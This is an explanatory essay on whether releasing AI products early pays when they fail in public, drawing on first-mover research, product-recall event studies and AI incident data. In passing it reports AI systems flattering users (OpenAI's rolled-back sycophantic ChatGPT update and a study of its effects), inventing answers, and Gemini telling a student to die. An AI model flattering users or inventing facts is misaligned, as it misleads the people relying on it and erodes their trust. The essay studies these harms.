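# Does shipping first pay when early AI products visibly misbehave?

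## The question and how it can be measured

Releasing an AI product early can win a company users, revenue and investment before rivals arrive, but the product may then fail in public, as when a chatbot invents facts or a self-driving car hits someone. The alternative is a safety delay, in which the company postpones the release or limits it to few users to reduce the risk of harm. Since the 1980s, economists have studied the rewards of entering a market first, mostly for ordinary goods. Whether releasing AI products first pays also matters to people outside the firms, because several developers are competing to build the most capable systems, and each has a reason to cut safety work if haste is profitable.

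OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of one such decision. In April 2025 the company had an update ready for the model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. The update did well in formal evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter its users and agree with them. It gave more weight to the favourable results, completed the rollout on 25 April, and began to undo it three days later. That reversal was a recall, which means withdrawing, disabling or rolling back a product already in use because of a fault. A week after the launch, OpenAI wrote that it had made the wrong call.

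Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, argued bluntly for speed in an internal email in early 2023. Schillace wrote that whichever firm ships first "is the long-term winner just because they got started first", and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks. The New York Times saw the email and described it in a report republished by Communications Today.

### Where a lead comes from, and how it leaks away

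We can't test whether shipping first pays without saying how being first leads to winning. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery recommend suspicion of any appeal to first-mover advantage that names no mechanism. First-mover advantage is the extra market share or profit that a firm gets because it entered first, other things equal. The pioneer is the firm that entered first, even if it has been forgotten. The early leader, which leads the category during its early growth, is often a different company. Lieberman and Montgomery accept four mechanisms: technology that rivals cannot easily copy, scarce assets that the pioneer can acquire early, costs that buyers face when they switch, and network effects, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it.

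Switching costs are the most obvious possible source of a first-mover advantage in AI. According to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, customers who switch leave behind their conversation history, the personalisation built on it, coding tools integrated with their company's systems, and prompts tuned to one model's quirks. How much this keeps people from switching is unclear. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models, the closed models of the four leading US laboratories carried 64% of traffic in January 2025 and 23% in July 2026, by Taboga's estimates. Their absolute use still grew nearly fortyfold, but total traffic grew faster. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service that makes switching easy, and ordinary subscribers may well be less likely to switch.

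Habit can matter even when users are free to switch. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed chatbot users in late 2025 and found that 82% used two or more. Yet people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. This looks like loyalty to the first tool people learned, although people who move between products may simply be harder to please. The sample was small and came mostly from technology forums.

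Users also give the developer data that rivals cannot buy, through their conversations, corrections and thumbs-down ratings, and Taboga counts this among the incumbents' main protections. A familiar brand helps with cautious customers such as banks and hospitals, which want a supplier they can hold to a contract. A firm that looks like the winner should find it easier to raise money and hire researchers, and can use both to stay ahead. But investors do not back only pioneers. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, clearly a follower, was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at about $30 billion within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026.

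Distribution deals are valuable to a pioneer that can get them because they put its product in front of people who weren't looking for it. Large firms often have distribution channels already. Around the Kimi K3 release, shares in Zhipu AI, a rival lab that sells little besides AI models, fell 35%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models but also own vast customer businesses, fell about 1% each.

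Followers have advantages too, and Lieberman and Montgomery think these often outweigh the pioneer's. The pioneer pays to educate buyers and to find out which designs fail. In studies they cite, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the original cost, and that rivals had duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years. AI followers may do even better. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests at less than a tenth of the price of o1-preview. A follower can also train its model on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation, though Taboga doubts that this transfers the skill of recovering from errors in long tasks. Where technology moves fast, a better product may also replace the pioneer's.

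Followers can learn from a pioneer's public failures. After April 2025, for example, any developer could read OpenAI's post-mortem and add a sycophancy test to its launch checks.

### A break-even rule

These considerations fit into one inequality. Let *V* be the value of the lead that the firm gives up by waiting, and *L* the firm's own loss if the product fails in public. Waiting pays the firm when

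(probability of failure if it releases now − probability if it waits) × *L* > *V*.

In a hypothetical case, delaying a launch by some months would give up a lead worth $2 billion but cut the chance of a public failure from 30% to 10%. The break-even loss is $2 billion divided by that 20-point reduction, or $10 billion. A firm that expects a failure to cost it $15 billion should therefore wait. If it expects to lose $5 billion, it should ship, because the delay would save it $1 billion on average and cost it $2 billion.

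In the same calculation, a small company has less to lose. A start-up worth $3 billion cannot lose $10 billion, whatever its product does, so on these numbers its owners never gain by waiting.

The inequality leaves out external harm, meaning harm that falls on people other than the firm and its customers and that the firm does not pay for. Suppose that the failure costs the firm $5 billion and bystanders another $40 billion. Waiting would then prevent an expected $9 billion of damage and give up a lead worth $2 billion, but the firm still does better by shipping because only $1 billion of that expected damage is its own. Waiting would pay for the firm only if courts or regulators made it bear at least an eighth of the bystanders' loss ($5 billion of the $40 billion). Society probably gives up less than $2 billion when the firm waits, since some of the customers the firm loses go to a competitor.

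Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one company provides a language model and several others build competing products on it. The provider may spend less on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because the other companies keep part of the benefit.

None of the quantities is fixed. The value of a lead depends on whether rivals also wait, and formal models of racing start from this dependence. A developer can also sometimes release a product to some users before others. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model a laboratory whose new system would help both attackers and defenders of computer networks. Giving it to the defenders first buys them time to repair their systems, and the best head start balances that protection against what the laboratory loses by delaying the general release.

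### Four kinds of fault

The probability of a public failure and the loss from it both depend on what sort of fault the product has.

Market pressure has the best chance of substituting for regulation when users dislike the fault, as they do with wrong answers, because customers notice and can leave. But they need a better product to switch to, and Awan and colleagues found that invented answers were among the most common frustrations on every platform, along with content filtering. Some users therefore see a safety measure as a defect.

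Sycophancy is a fault that some users like. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on quarrels with people such as friends and partners. In the first, participants read about an invented dispute; in the second, they discussed a real one of their own with a chatbot. Those who got the flattering version became more certain that they were right, and less willing to make amends (by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second). They also rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. For a fault of this kind, *L* could even be negative, at least until outsiders object. OpenAI's trial users had liked the April update, but the company still had to withdraw it within days.

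Other faults hurt third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images made without the consent of the person shown, where the user gets what they asked for and the victim is harmed. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) offer indirect evidence on how much such harm costs the firm. They matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings in which US-listed companies must warn investors of material risks. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Two incidents from November 2024, both involving Google's parent Alphabet, illustrate the difference. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had warned of in its filings. Changes to its search engine cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by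 60–80%, and no filing before or after mentioned that type of risk. The simplest reading is that the unmentioned harms cost the companies little, but Allmendinger and colleagues observed disclosures rather than costs, so they cannot rule out that these harms cost something.

Some faults go unnoticed or cannot be traced to a maker. For these, the chance of a public failure is close to zero whether or not the firm waits, so the rule never favours waiting. Evidence on such faults is thin almost by definition. *RealHarm* (2025), a review of failures in deployed language-model applications, lists damage to reputation in almost 90% of cases, but it includes only publicly reported failures, so the figure cannot show how often failures in general damage a reputation. Companies rarely report their own failures. Of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched, the firm itself reported fewer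 than 2%. Most of the faults that can be studied are therefore visible misbehaviour, meaning faults that the public sees and can trace to their maker.

### What a share price can show

For a listed company, the usual way to estimate *L* is an event study, which infers the cost of an event from the unusual movement of the share price around it. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the standard procedure. The researcher takes a stretch of trading days before the event, 120 or 250 of them for example, and estimates how the share normally moves with the market:

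expected return = α + β × market return.

Here α is the share's average drift and β its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day its chatbot publicly misbehaves, the market falls 1% and the share falls 6%. The market accounts for a fall of 1.2%, which leaves an abnormal return of −4.8%, or a loss of $24 billion. Part of that loss reflects what investors expect the company to pay for repairs, fines and damages. The rest is the reputational cost, which comes from buyers or investors trusting the company less.

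A sudden fall in a share's price is easier to distinguish from noise over a short window. If the share's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points a day, a fall of 4.8% in one day is more than three times the usual noise. Over ten days the noise grows by a factor of the square root of ten, to about 4.7 points, so the same fall is about the size of the usual noise. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, consider short-window results quite reliable but urge extreme caution about windows of a year or more. This is a problem here because lost trust may take years to show up in sales.

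The method also measures only the part of a loss that investors did not expect. If they had put the chance of a failure at 30%, the price already reflected 30% of the loss, so a fall of $24 billion implies a full loss of about $34 billion. Other news can also move the price. Taboga does not attribute the price falls around Kimi K3 to its release, because the same three days brought company earnings, a wider repricing of chip shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Losses are also hard to detect when they are small relative to the company. A failure that costs a $3 trillion company $1 billion moves its share price by only 0.03%.

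Private companies have no share price, which is a serious gap here because Allmendinger and colleagues found more incidents linked to OpenAI than to any US-listed company except Alphabet. For the July 2026 episode, Taboga had to use futures on OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading developer. These futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, possibly with few buyers and sellers. Funding rounds also provide valuations, but they come months apart and reflect everything that happened in between.

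### What a case cannot show

If a firm ships early, suffers a scandal and doubles its users within a year, that growth does not show whether the scandal did harm or whether shipping early helped. The firm might have tripled its users without the scandal, or lost the market altogether by waiting six months, and researchers cannot observe either alternative. Comparing it with a rival that waited only partly solves the problem, because firms do not choose their timing at random. Lieberman and Montgomery point out that a pioneer may succeed because of the skills that allowed it to be early, in which case it would also have done well entering second. Successful delays are even harder to study. When a company finds a fault before launch and fixes it, the product may come out later, but there is no incident or abnormal return to measure.

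Studying only the companies that survived causes a different error, because it makes pioneers look more successful than they were. If five of ten pioneers fail and the other five end up with an average market share of 30%, the average for all ten is 15%, but someone who counts only the survivors will report 30%. This mistake is easy to make because business records often begin with the first firm that succeeded. When Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used historical records to count the failures, pioneers looked much worse. Stories about AI launches carry the same risk, since people remember the company that grew enormous after shipping a flawed product and forget the ones that closed.

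A fair comparison has to track users, revenue, share price or valuation, legal cost, and survival in every case. These outcomes can move in different directions. Lieberman and Montgomery note that most research on pioneers measures market share because it is the easiest to find, and that the evidence on profit and survival is mixed. A chatbot company can gain users during a scandal and then lose the added revenue in lawsuits. A start-up that sells itself to a larger firm at a good price disappears from the survival figures, even though its founders may have wanted to sell.

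## How pioneers fared in older markets

Most studies published in the 1980s found that pioneers won large market shares and kept them. Many of these studies used PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), a database in which companies reported on their own business units. MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?* gives the averages: pioneers held about 30% of their markets, early followers 19% and late entrants 13%. In *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands* (1986), Glen Urban and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate set of 82 consumer brands. The second brand to enter won a market share 71% as large as the pioneer's, and the third won a share 58% as large. In a market with only three brands, the pioneer would therefore hold about 44% (1 divided by (1 + 0.71 + 0.58)). The trade magazine Advertising Age listed 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19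 of which still led in 1983.

Both databases covered only firms that had survived. PIMS also relied on one informant in each business to say whether it had been "one of the pioneers". On that basis, 52% of businesses were labelled pioneers, sometimes several in the same category. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) doubted these answers because an employee may not know who entered a market decades ago, and people at a dominant firm easily come to believe that it was first.

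### Counting the failures

Golder and Tellis relied on what people wrote while each market was young, drawing on 450 articles and 125 books. This method can give surprising answers. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine Financial World described Howard Johnson's as the "pioneer in restaurant franchising", though most people would now guess McDonald's.

Golder and Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Fourteen of the categories, including flour, soap and tea, were too old for anyone to identify the pioneer, so the main results come from the other 36. They began with 17 categories of fairly recent consumer goods. The results surprised them, so they added 12 categories from the Advertising Age list and seven with famous pioneers, two groups that should have favoured pioneers.

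| | Failed | Average market share | Still leading the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneers in PIMS | not counted | about 30% | almost half |
| Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| Early leaders in Golder and Tellis | 8% | 28% | 53% |

Golder and Tellis counted a pioneer as a failure if its original brand stopped selling in that category, and 17 of the 36 failed. Pioneers averaged a 10% market share with failures counted as zero, and survivors alone averaged 19%. Leaving out failures explains about half of the gap between that 10% and the 30% in the older studies. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to surveys that named the wrong firm as pioneer. Pioneers failed far more often in durable goods (67%) than in non-durable ones (28%), probably because technology changes more in durables. In categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for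 five years.

Only four pioneers still led their categories: Crisco in vegetable shortening, Coca-Cola in cola, Bell in telephones and RCA in colour television. Golder and Tellis thought Crisco was the only one whose position clearly came from being first. Bell, for example, dominated telephones only after it settled a patent dispute with Western Union by agreeing to pay 20% of its revenue for 17 years.

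The early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers on average, or five years in the post-war categories. Chux started selling disposable nappies in 1950, and Pampers, which came to dominate the market, followed in 1961. The early leaders' average market share was close to what PIMS had reported for pioneers, so Golder and Tellis suspected that the surveys had confused the two.

Golder and Tellis's study is much stronger evidence that pioneers aren't guaranteed success than that firms benefit from waiting. The table compares pioneers with early leaders, which by definition had already beaten their rivals during the category's early growth. A firm deciding whether to wait needs to know how *all* later entrants fared, including those that failed, and Golder and Tellis give no failure rate for them. They do cite a consultancy's estimate that about a third of new products fail, which makes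 the pioneers' 47% failure rate look bad but not extraordinary. A review that Lieberman and Montgomery cite found no relation between order of entry and long-term survival.

### Was Xerox first?

The results also depend on how the market is defined. Golder and Tellis name 3M as the pioneer of copying machines, in 1950, and treat Xerox as a later entrant. When Xerox launched its copier in 1959, Business Week counted about 30 manufacturers, most of which were already selling copying machines. Lieberman and Montgomery consider this definition of the market inappropriate. In their view, Xerox pioneered a different product, the plain-paper copier.

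Golder and Tellis anticipated the objection that their categories were too broad. If researchers draw categories narrowly enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of its own subcategory, and no evidence could count against first-mover advantage. Their sample also includes five fairly narrow categories, such as light beer and dandruff shampoo, and a later entrant led each one.

Both sides have a point about Xerox, but reclassifying it would only raise the number of pioneers that still lead from four to five out of 36, or from 11% to 14%. Matching the PIMS figure of almost half would take more than a dozen such changes.

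Whether ChatGPT was a pioneer also depends on how its category is defined. Chatbots had existed for decades when it appeared, so in that broad category it was an early leader. It counts as a pioneer only if the category is something like general-purpose assistants built on large language models. A company that rushes out a product to repeat ChatGPT's success may therefore be mistaking an early leader's success for a pioneer's.

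Lieberman never published an empirical study of first-mover advantage. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, he tried to test the idea on internet companies of the 1990s but gave up, partly because he could not decide whether a firm that entered two days after another was also a first mover. In 2026 he told the magazine that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". His chapter with Montgomery sounds more favourable, since it describes market-share advantages as fairly common. Both statements can be true if many pioneers disappear before anyone measures their share.

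Lieberman's practical advice in *First mover advantage* (2010), an encyclopedia entry, depends on the firm's size. A large, established firm should usually follow quickly once a pioneer has paid to create the market, because it has the marketing and manufacturing to scale up fast and would put those assets at risk by committing them too early. A small start-up has little choice but to pioneer a market or a niche within it. This fits the break-even rule, under which a small company has less to lose from a public failure.

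### Share is not profit

In a 1997 analysis described by UCLA Anderson Review, Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon examined how the design of earlier studies on pioneering had affected the results. Studies that measured success by market share were far more likely to find that pioneers had an advantage. When VanderWerf and Mahon excluded those studies and some others with questionable designs, they found no evidence of an advantage.

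*Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?* (Boulding and Christen, 2003) used PIMS data to estimate profits. Pioneers earned more than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years and less after that. They kept an advantage with customers, but their higher costs eventually outweighed it. Patents, a strong market position and customers who learned little about the alternatives helped some pioneers stay ahead.

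Twelve years of extra profit is a good reason to be first, even if losses follow. At a discount rate of 15% a year, a dollar lost 13 years from now costs an investor only about 16 cents today. But these were again surviving businesses, so the twelve-year figure leaves out pioneers that went bankrupt early.

### When entering early has paid

Slow technical change is probably the most important condition for a pioneer to keep its lead. Lieberman and Montgomery use a scheme by Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla, who sort markets by how quickly technology and demand change. With Scotch tape, both changed slowly, and a pioneer could hope for a durable lead. With sewing machines, demand grew quickly while the technology changed slowly, which suited a pioneer that could expand production and distribution. With digital cameras, the technology changed quickly while demand grew slowly, and a pioneer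 could expect little advantage even in the short term. With personal computers, both changed quickly, and a pioneer could hope at best for a quick profit and a timely exit.

In *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra (2002) studied 36 product categories. Pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. In the 12 categories where the researchers could measure buyers' tastes, pioneers did better where buyers cared about variety and worse where they cared about quality. A plausible reason is that a pioneer can take the most popular position and leave rivals the others when tastes differ, but a better product can win all the buyers if they agree on what is better.

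Kellogg Insight's *The Second-Mover Advantage* (2013) explains that high switching costs help pioneers keep their established customers, leaving late entrants to compete only for new ones. Network effects help pioneers less reliably. In a study of 45 office products and consumer durables that Lieberman and Montgomery cite, pioneers overall survived for less time where network effects were stronger, but the opposite was true for radical, technology-heavy products.

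A pioneer also gains from a long period without competitors. Huff and Robinson (1994), in *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, studied surviving brands in 34 categories of everyday consumer goods. Pioneers that had been alone longer had a larger advantage, and second entrants took more than two decades to erase it. Such head starts have become rare. Lieberman and Montgomery report that competitors took almost 33 years on average to follow a major innovation at the start of the twentieth century, but 3.4 years for innovations of 1967–86.

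### Do AI models meet these conditions?

The conditions that helped pioneers in older markets mostly don't hold in AI. The technology changes fast, and DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after OpenAI previewed it. Many buyers also agree that a better model gives correct answers and working code, and they can compare models using public tests. Software developers who reach many models through one marketplace can switch easily. On this evidence, an AI pioneer should expect a shorter lead than most of the firms in the older studies had.

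That could change if switching becomes harder as assistants remember more about their users and run inside more companies' systems, although a rival could make it easier by letting customers import their history. Companion apps may also be an exception, because people choose them for personality, and pioneering is most attractive where a product's value is subjective, according to Kellogg Insight.

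A pioneer can keep its lead even when its product is easy to copy. Money market funds are simple to imitate, yet in figures that Lieberman and Montgomery cite, the first funds of their kind averaged 29% of the market, the second 19% and the third 6%.

AI developers enter the market again with every new generation of models, whereas the pessimistic view also assumes that a firm enters only once. In memory chips, Samsung was first with successive generations, charged high prices while it had few competitors, and spent the profits on being first again. The leading AI developers may be able to do this if customers pay well for the best model during the months before rivals match it. But a new generation can also erase a lead. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2016 study of European mobile operators in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit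 when the third generation arrived.

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses simulations to explore when a lead in artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) would last. In some simulations technology spreads and rivals catch up, while in others a modest lead grows into dominance, either because use of the product generates data for improving it or because profits pay for infrastructure that rivals cannot match. These simulations can help identify what to watch for, but they cannot establish which case applies to today's market. The leading US laboratories' falling share on OpenRouter suggests that rivals are catching up, at least among customers who can switch easily.

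None of the older evidence supports the claim in Schillace's email that a difference of weeks can decide the long-term winner. The early leaders in Golder and Tellis arrived years after the pioneers, and only long head starts helped in Huff and Robinson's data.

### Early entry is not the same as faulty entry

All of these studies measure when a firm entered, but hardly any account for whether its product was ready. In the break-even rule, they help to estimate *V*, the value of the lead, but not *L*, the firm's loss from a public failure. They may even understate *V*. If many pioneers failed because they rushed out bad products, a pioneer with a sound product could expect to do better than the average pioneer in these studies.

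A few studies come close to separating timing from quality. Golder and Tellis cite a 1985 analysis of PIMS data in which pioneers of consumer goods had an average market share of 29%. After adjustment for product quality, price, advertising and other differences, the effect of being first was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Pioneers may therefore have done well because they sold better products or promoted them more. But the adjustment could understate the benefit of being first, because a pioneer has more time to improve its product, and controlling for quality removes that part of the benefit.

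*Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) compared late entrants that had innovated with those that had not. Customers bought the innovative products again more often than the pioneer's, and these products also slowed the pioneer's growth. Late entrants without an innovation had fewer repeat purchases and less effective marketing than the pioneer. Waiting seems to help a firm when it uses the time to make something buyers prefer. Delaying an AI product for safety work might therefore help if the work reduces invented answers. It probably would not if the work mainly makes the product refuse more requests, or if the people it protects are not customers.

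Two Apple projects illustrate the trade-off between speed and performance. The paper *New Product Development* describes how Apple tried to make major leaps with its Lisa and Macintosh computers in the early 1980s. The launch slipped by several quarters, and Apple's earnings fell sharply. A decade later Apple was early to market with the Newton, a handheld computer. Jain, Bayus and Rao concluded in *Too Little, Too Early* that it had arrived too soon and performed too poorly.

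The Newton's weaknesses mainly disappointed the people who bought it. A dangerous drug or car can also injure others and lead to lawsuits and a recall. None of these studies measured how much such a failure harms a pioneer compared with a follower.

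## What recalls and AI failures cost in the stock market

Car recalls offer a long record of what a public product failure costs the manufacturer. The manufacturer announces the fault on a known date, its shares are usually publicly traded, and outsiders can estimate the repair bill.

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that shareholders lost far more from drug and car recalls than the recalls cost directly. Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, puts their estimate at twelve times the direct cost. Jarrell and Peltzman concluded that such losses were enough to deter companies from making hazardous products. If they were right, there would be much less need for regulators to do so.

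Three years later, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car data in a paper with the same title. They kept 29 recalls and found a significant effect on the share price for only one of them.

### Why the car studies disagree

An event study needs a period without other recalls before each one it measures, and carmakers that announced several recalls a year rarely had one. When Hoffer and colleagues re-examined Jarrell and Peltzman's 63 car recalls, they therefore dropped those that came within 120 days of another, since each could distort the estimate for the other. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, an undergraduate thesis (Stephan, 2018), reports an average abnormal return over the eleven trading days around the announcement of −2.48% for the original 63 recalls and −0.31% for the 29 left after the re-examination. If direct costs were the same, the shareholders'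 loss would fall from twelve times those costs to about one and a half times.

But a smaller sample also makes a real loss harder to detect. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points a day, the average over 29 recalls has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The −0.31% that Hoffer and colleagues found would then be just compatible with a true loss of 2%.

The measured effect also depends on which days a study includes. Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, studied 91 major car recalls between 1967 and 1983 that the Wall Street Journal had not reported on in advance. Share prices fell by 0.64% over the day before and the day of the announcement, then rose by 1.11% over the sixth and seventh days after it. None of the periods that Jarrell and Peltzman examined included the sixth day, so they could have measured the fall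 and missed the recovery. Bromiley and Marcus left open whether investors had overreacted at first or the rebound was due to chance.

| | Recalls | Trading days measured | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63 | 5 before to 5 after | −2.48% |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29 | 5 before to 5 after | −0.31% |
| Bromiley and Marcus | 91 | day before and day of recall | −0.64% |
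| Bromiley and Marcus | 91 | 6th and 7th days after | +1.11% |
| Stephan | 201 | 5 before to 5 after | +0.3% |

Bromiley and Marcus also split their recalls into four two-year periods and found that share prices fell significantly only in 1977–78. The US road-safety agency was then enforcing the rules so vigorously that it recalled more cars than manufacturers built. Even in those years, only Ford's and Chrysler's shares fell significantly. Ford was in the middle of a scandal over its Pinto, and Chrysler was at risk of bankruptcy. Jarrell and Peltzman's data included these years, so their average may depend heavily on two companies in unusual trouble.

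Unrelated news adds further noise. On 64% of the recall days, the Wall Street Journal ran another story about the same company. Averaging over many recalls cancels out much of this noise, but individual managers may see only a few. Because the share price rose in about 40% of cases, those managers would learn little about the loss, and it is unlikely to deter them.

Investors may also have come to expect a certain number of recalls. Stephan offers this as one explanation for finding an average stock return indistinguishable from zero across 201 recalls of more than 250,000 vehicles each, announced between 1980 and 2016. The average for routine recalls is therefore a poor guide to the cost of an unexpected scandal.

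Together, the car studies suggest that the average recall costs shareholders little, and that losses are larger when the company is already weak or in a scandal. The pattern may differ for other products. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* examined 1,460 recalls of all kinds that US agencies announced between 1990 and 2014, and found that share prices fell significantly on the announcement dates, by amounts that varied by industry.

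That larger study also found that rivals' shares rose briefly after a recall, whereas Jarrell and Peltzman found that rival carmakers lost value. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to wait, because a rival's failure helps it if customers switch to competitors but hurts it if they lose faith in the whole category, even when its own product avoids the fault.

### The Pinto as a launch decision

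Bromiley and Marcus used Ford's Pinto to work through a calculation much like the break-even rule. Ford brought the car to market in 38 months instead of the usual 43, with a dangerous fuel tank. A federal investigation in 1978 attributed 27 deaths and 24 serious injuries to it. The company's expected gain from selling a defective product is

extra income from the defective product − probability of a recall × cost of the recall.

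Ford saved $11–23 per car by leaving the tank as it was, or $16.5–34.5 million over 1.5 million cars (all figures are in 1981 dollars). Bromiley and Marcus estimate that launching early earned it another $12.4–20.1 million in profit. Lawsuits cost it $23.6–33.6 million. Without a recall, Ford would have come out $5.3–21 million ahead, so lawsuits alone would not have deterred it.

A recall cost between $34 million and $151 million, depending mainly on how many sales the carmaker lost as a result. Selling the defective car paid off only if the chance of a recall was below about 4% on the most cautious combination of these figures, or below 62% on the most favourable.

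The estimated gain from the early launch looks ten times too small, however. Bromiley and Marcus assume that a five-month delay would have lost Ford 95,000 sales at $6,500 each. That comes to $618 million, but they give $62.8 million. With the same profit margin, the corrected figure raises Ford's gain before any recall to roughly $115–200 million. Even at the highest estimate of the recall's cost, waiting would then have been worthwhile only if Ford had thought a recall at least 76% likely. The true gain was probably smaller, because some buyers would have waited for the car, but launching early was still worth far more than Bromiley and Marcus calculated.

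The calculation also favoured speed because victims' lawsuits cost Ford so little. Bromiley and Marcus allowed about $0.5 million for each pending or likely lawsuit.

### What a reputation is worth

Jovanovic offers a way to estimate the value of a firm's reputation from falls in its share price. In this model, buyers pay before they know how good a product is. More effort by the firm makes defects less likely, but effort is costly and buyers cannot see it. If a defect appears, the firm must recall the product and compensate its customers in full. Buyers take the recall as a sign of low effort and pay less for what the firm sells next. The firm's value drops to the cost of setting up a new firm, then recovers as time passes without another recall.

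The firm's incentives drive that recovery. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and the firm keeps adding effort until, in the model's units,

effort = reputation it would lose in a recall + compensation it would have to pay.

Just after a recall, a firm has no reputation left to lose, so it works only hard enough to limit the compensation. As its reputation grows, it has more to protect and works harder. Buyers expect this and pay more, which raises the firm's value further.

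Buyers in the model treat a newcomer like a firm that has just had a recall. If AI markets work this way, a start-up that pioneers a new kind of product has the least reason to be careful early on, when its product is least tested.

Jovanovic fitted the model to 48,000 US vehicle-recall records from 1978–2007, in which recalls became less likely the longer a product had gone without one. Reputation was worth an estimated 8.3% of the book value of a firm's capital on average, with a maximum of about 11.5%. At that average, a carmaker with $100 billion of capital would have a reputation worth about $8 billion.

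That estimate depends on the disputed car studies. Jovanovic had no direct data on recall costs and assumed, based on earlier event studies, that a recall lowers a firm's value by six or twelve times its direct cost. If the true multiple is closer to one and a half, reputation is probably worth less. The fitted model also implies that the average recall destroys about 7% of a firm's value, nearly three times what even Jarrell and Peltzman measured. Jovanovic replies that most companies sell several products, so a company's share price understates the damage to the faulty product. The recall rate may also fall because many faults show up early in a product's life, however hard the manufacturer tries.

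In this model, reputation alone gives firms too little incentive to be careful. Jovanovic estimates that buyers get only 26% of the benefit they would have if they could observe firms' effort and pay for it. He proposes a tax on each recall, equal to 55–60% of the average firm's value, and a steady subsidy of 1–2% of that value a year. A typical $100 billion company would pay about $60 billion for a recall and receive about $1 billion a year otherwise. The tax has to be this large because recalls are rare. The subsidy returns on average what the tax takes, so that careful firms can stay in business. In the model, the policy cuts the yearly chance of a recall from about 15% to under 2%.

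The size of the benefit depends on how the cost of effort rises. Jovanovic notes that with a different cost curve the market could already be close to the best outcome. The tax would also do less to deter start-ups, which have less to lose.

A bigger problem with applying the tax to AI is that the model assumes every defect becomes public and leads to a recall, whereas AI companies often decide for themselves whether to withdraw a product. A tax on withdrawal would have given OpenAI a strong reason to leave its sycophantic update in place in April 2025. Taxing the fault would be safer than taxing the recall, but the authorities would then have to find the fault themselves.

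Some independent evidence supports the part of the model in which firms with more reputation have more to lose. Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, studied US car recalls from 1975 to 1999 and found that recalls hurt later sales more for highly regarded manufacturers. Because they measured sales, their result does not depend on the disputed share-price estimates. Buyers apparently expected more of these manufacturers and reacted more strongly when a product disappointed them.

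The penalty was smaller for companies that had few equally respected competitors or were known as specialists. Makers of general-purpose AI assistants seem to fit neither description, since several well-known companies sell similar products. An established company might therefore lose more customers than an unknown start-up after the same mistake, which gives it more reason to wait.

### Event studies of AI failures

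*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell on average, and fell more at small companies than at large ones. Failures of accuracy lowered prices the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. Recent failures had a larger effect than older ones.

The ranking makes sense if investors care mainly about paying customers. A wrong answer spoils the product for the person who bought it, while an unfair decision often hurts someone else, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software. The reason small companies lose more is less clear, but they may depend on a single product, so the same failure affects a larger part of the business.

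*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found a much larger average short-term loss, 21.04%, at five US banks and financial firms. Shares in the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days.

Five companies are too few to support a general estimate. If one company's stock fell by 85% and the other four fell by 5% each, the average loss would be 21%, even though most lost only 5%. If the losses instead had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is plausible with an average this large, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 58% loss to a 16% gain. The five companies also had higher bankruptcy risk and weaker cash flow than firms without AI incidents. The incidents could have caused this, but companies already in difficulty may also suffer more from bad news, as Chrysler did.

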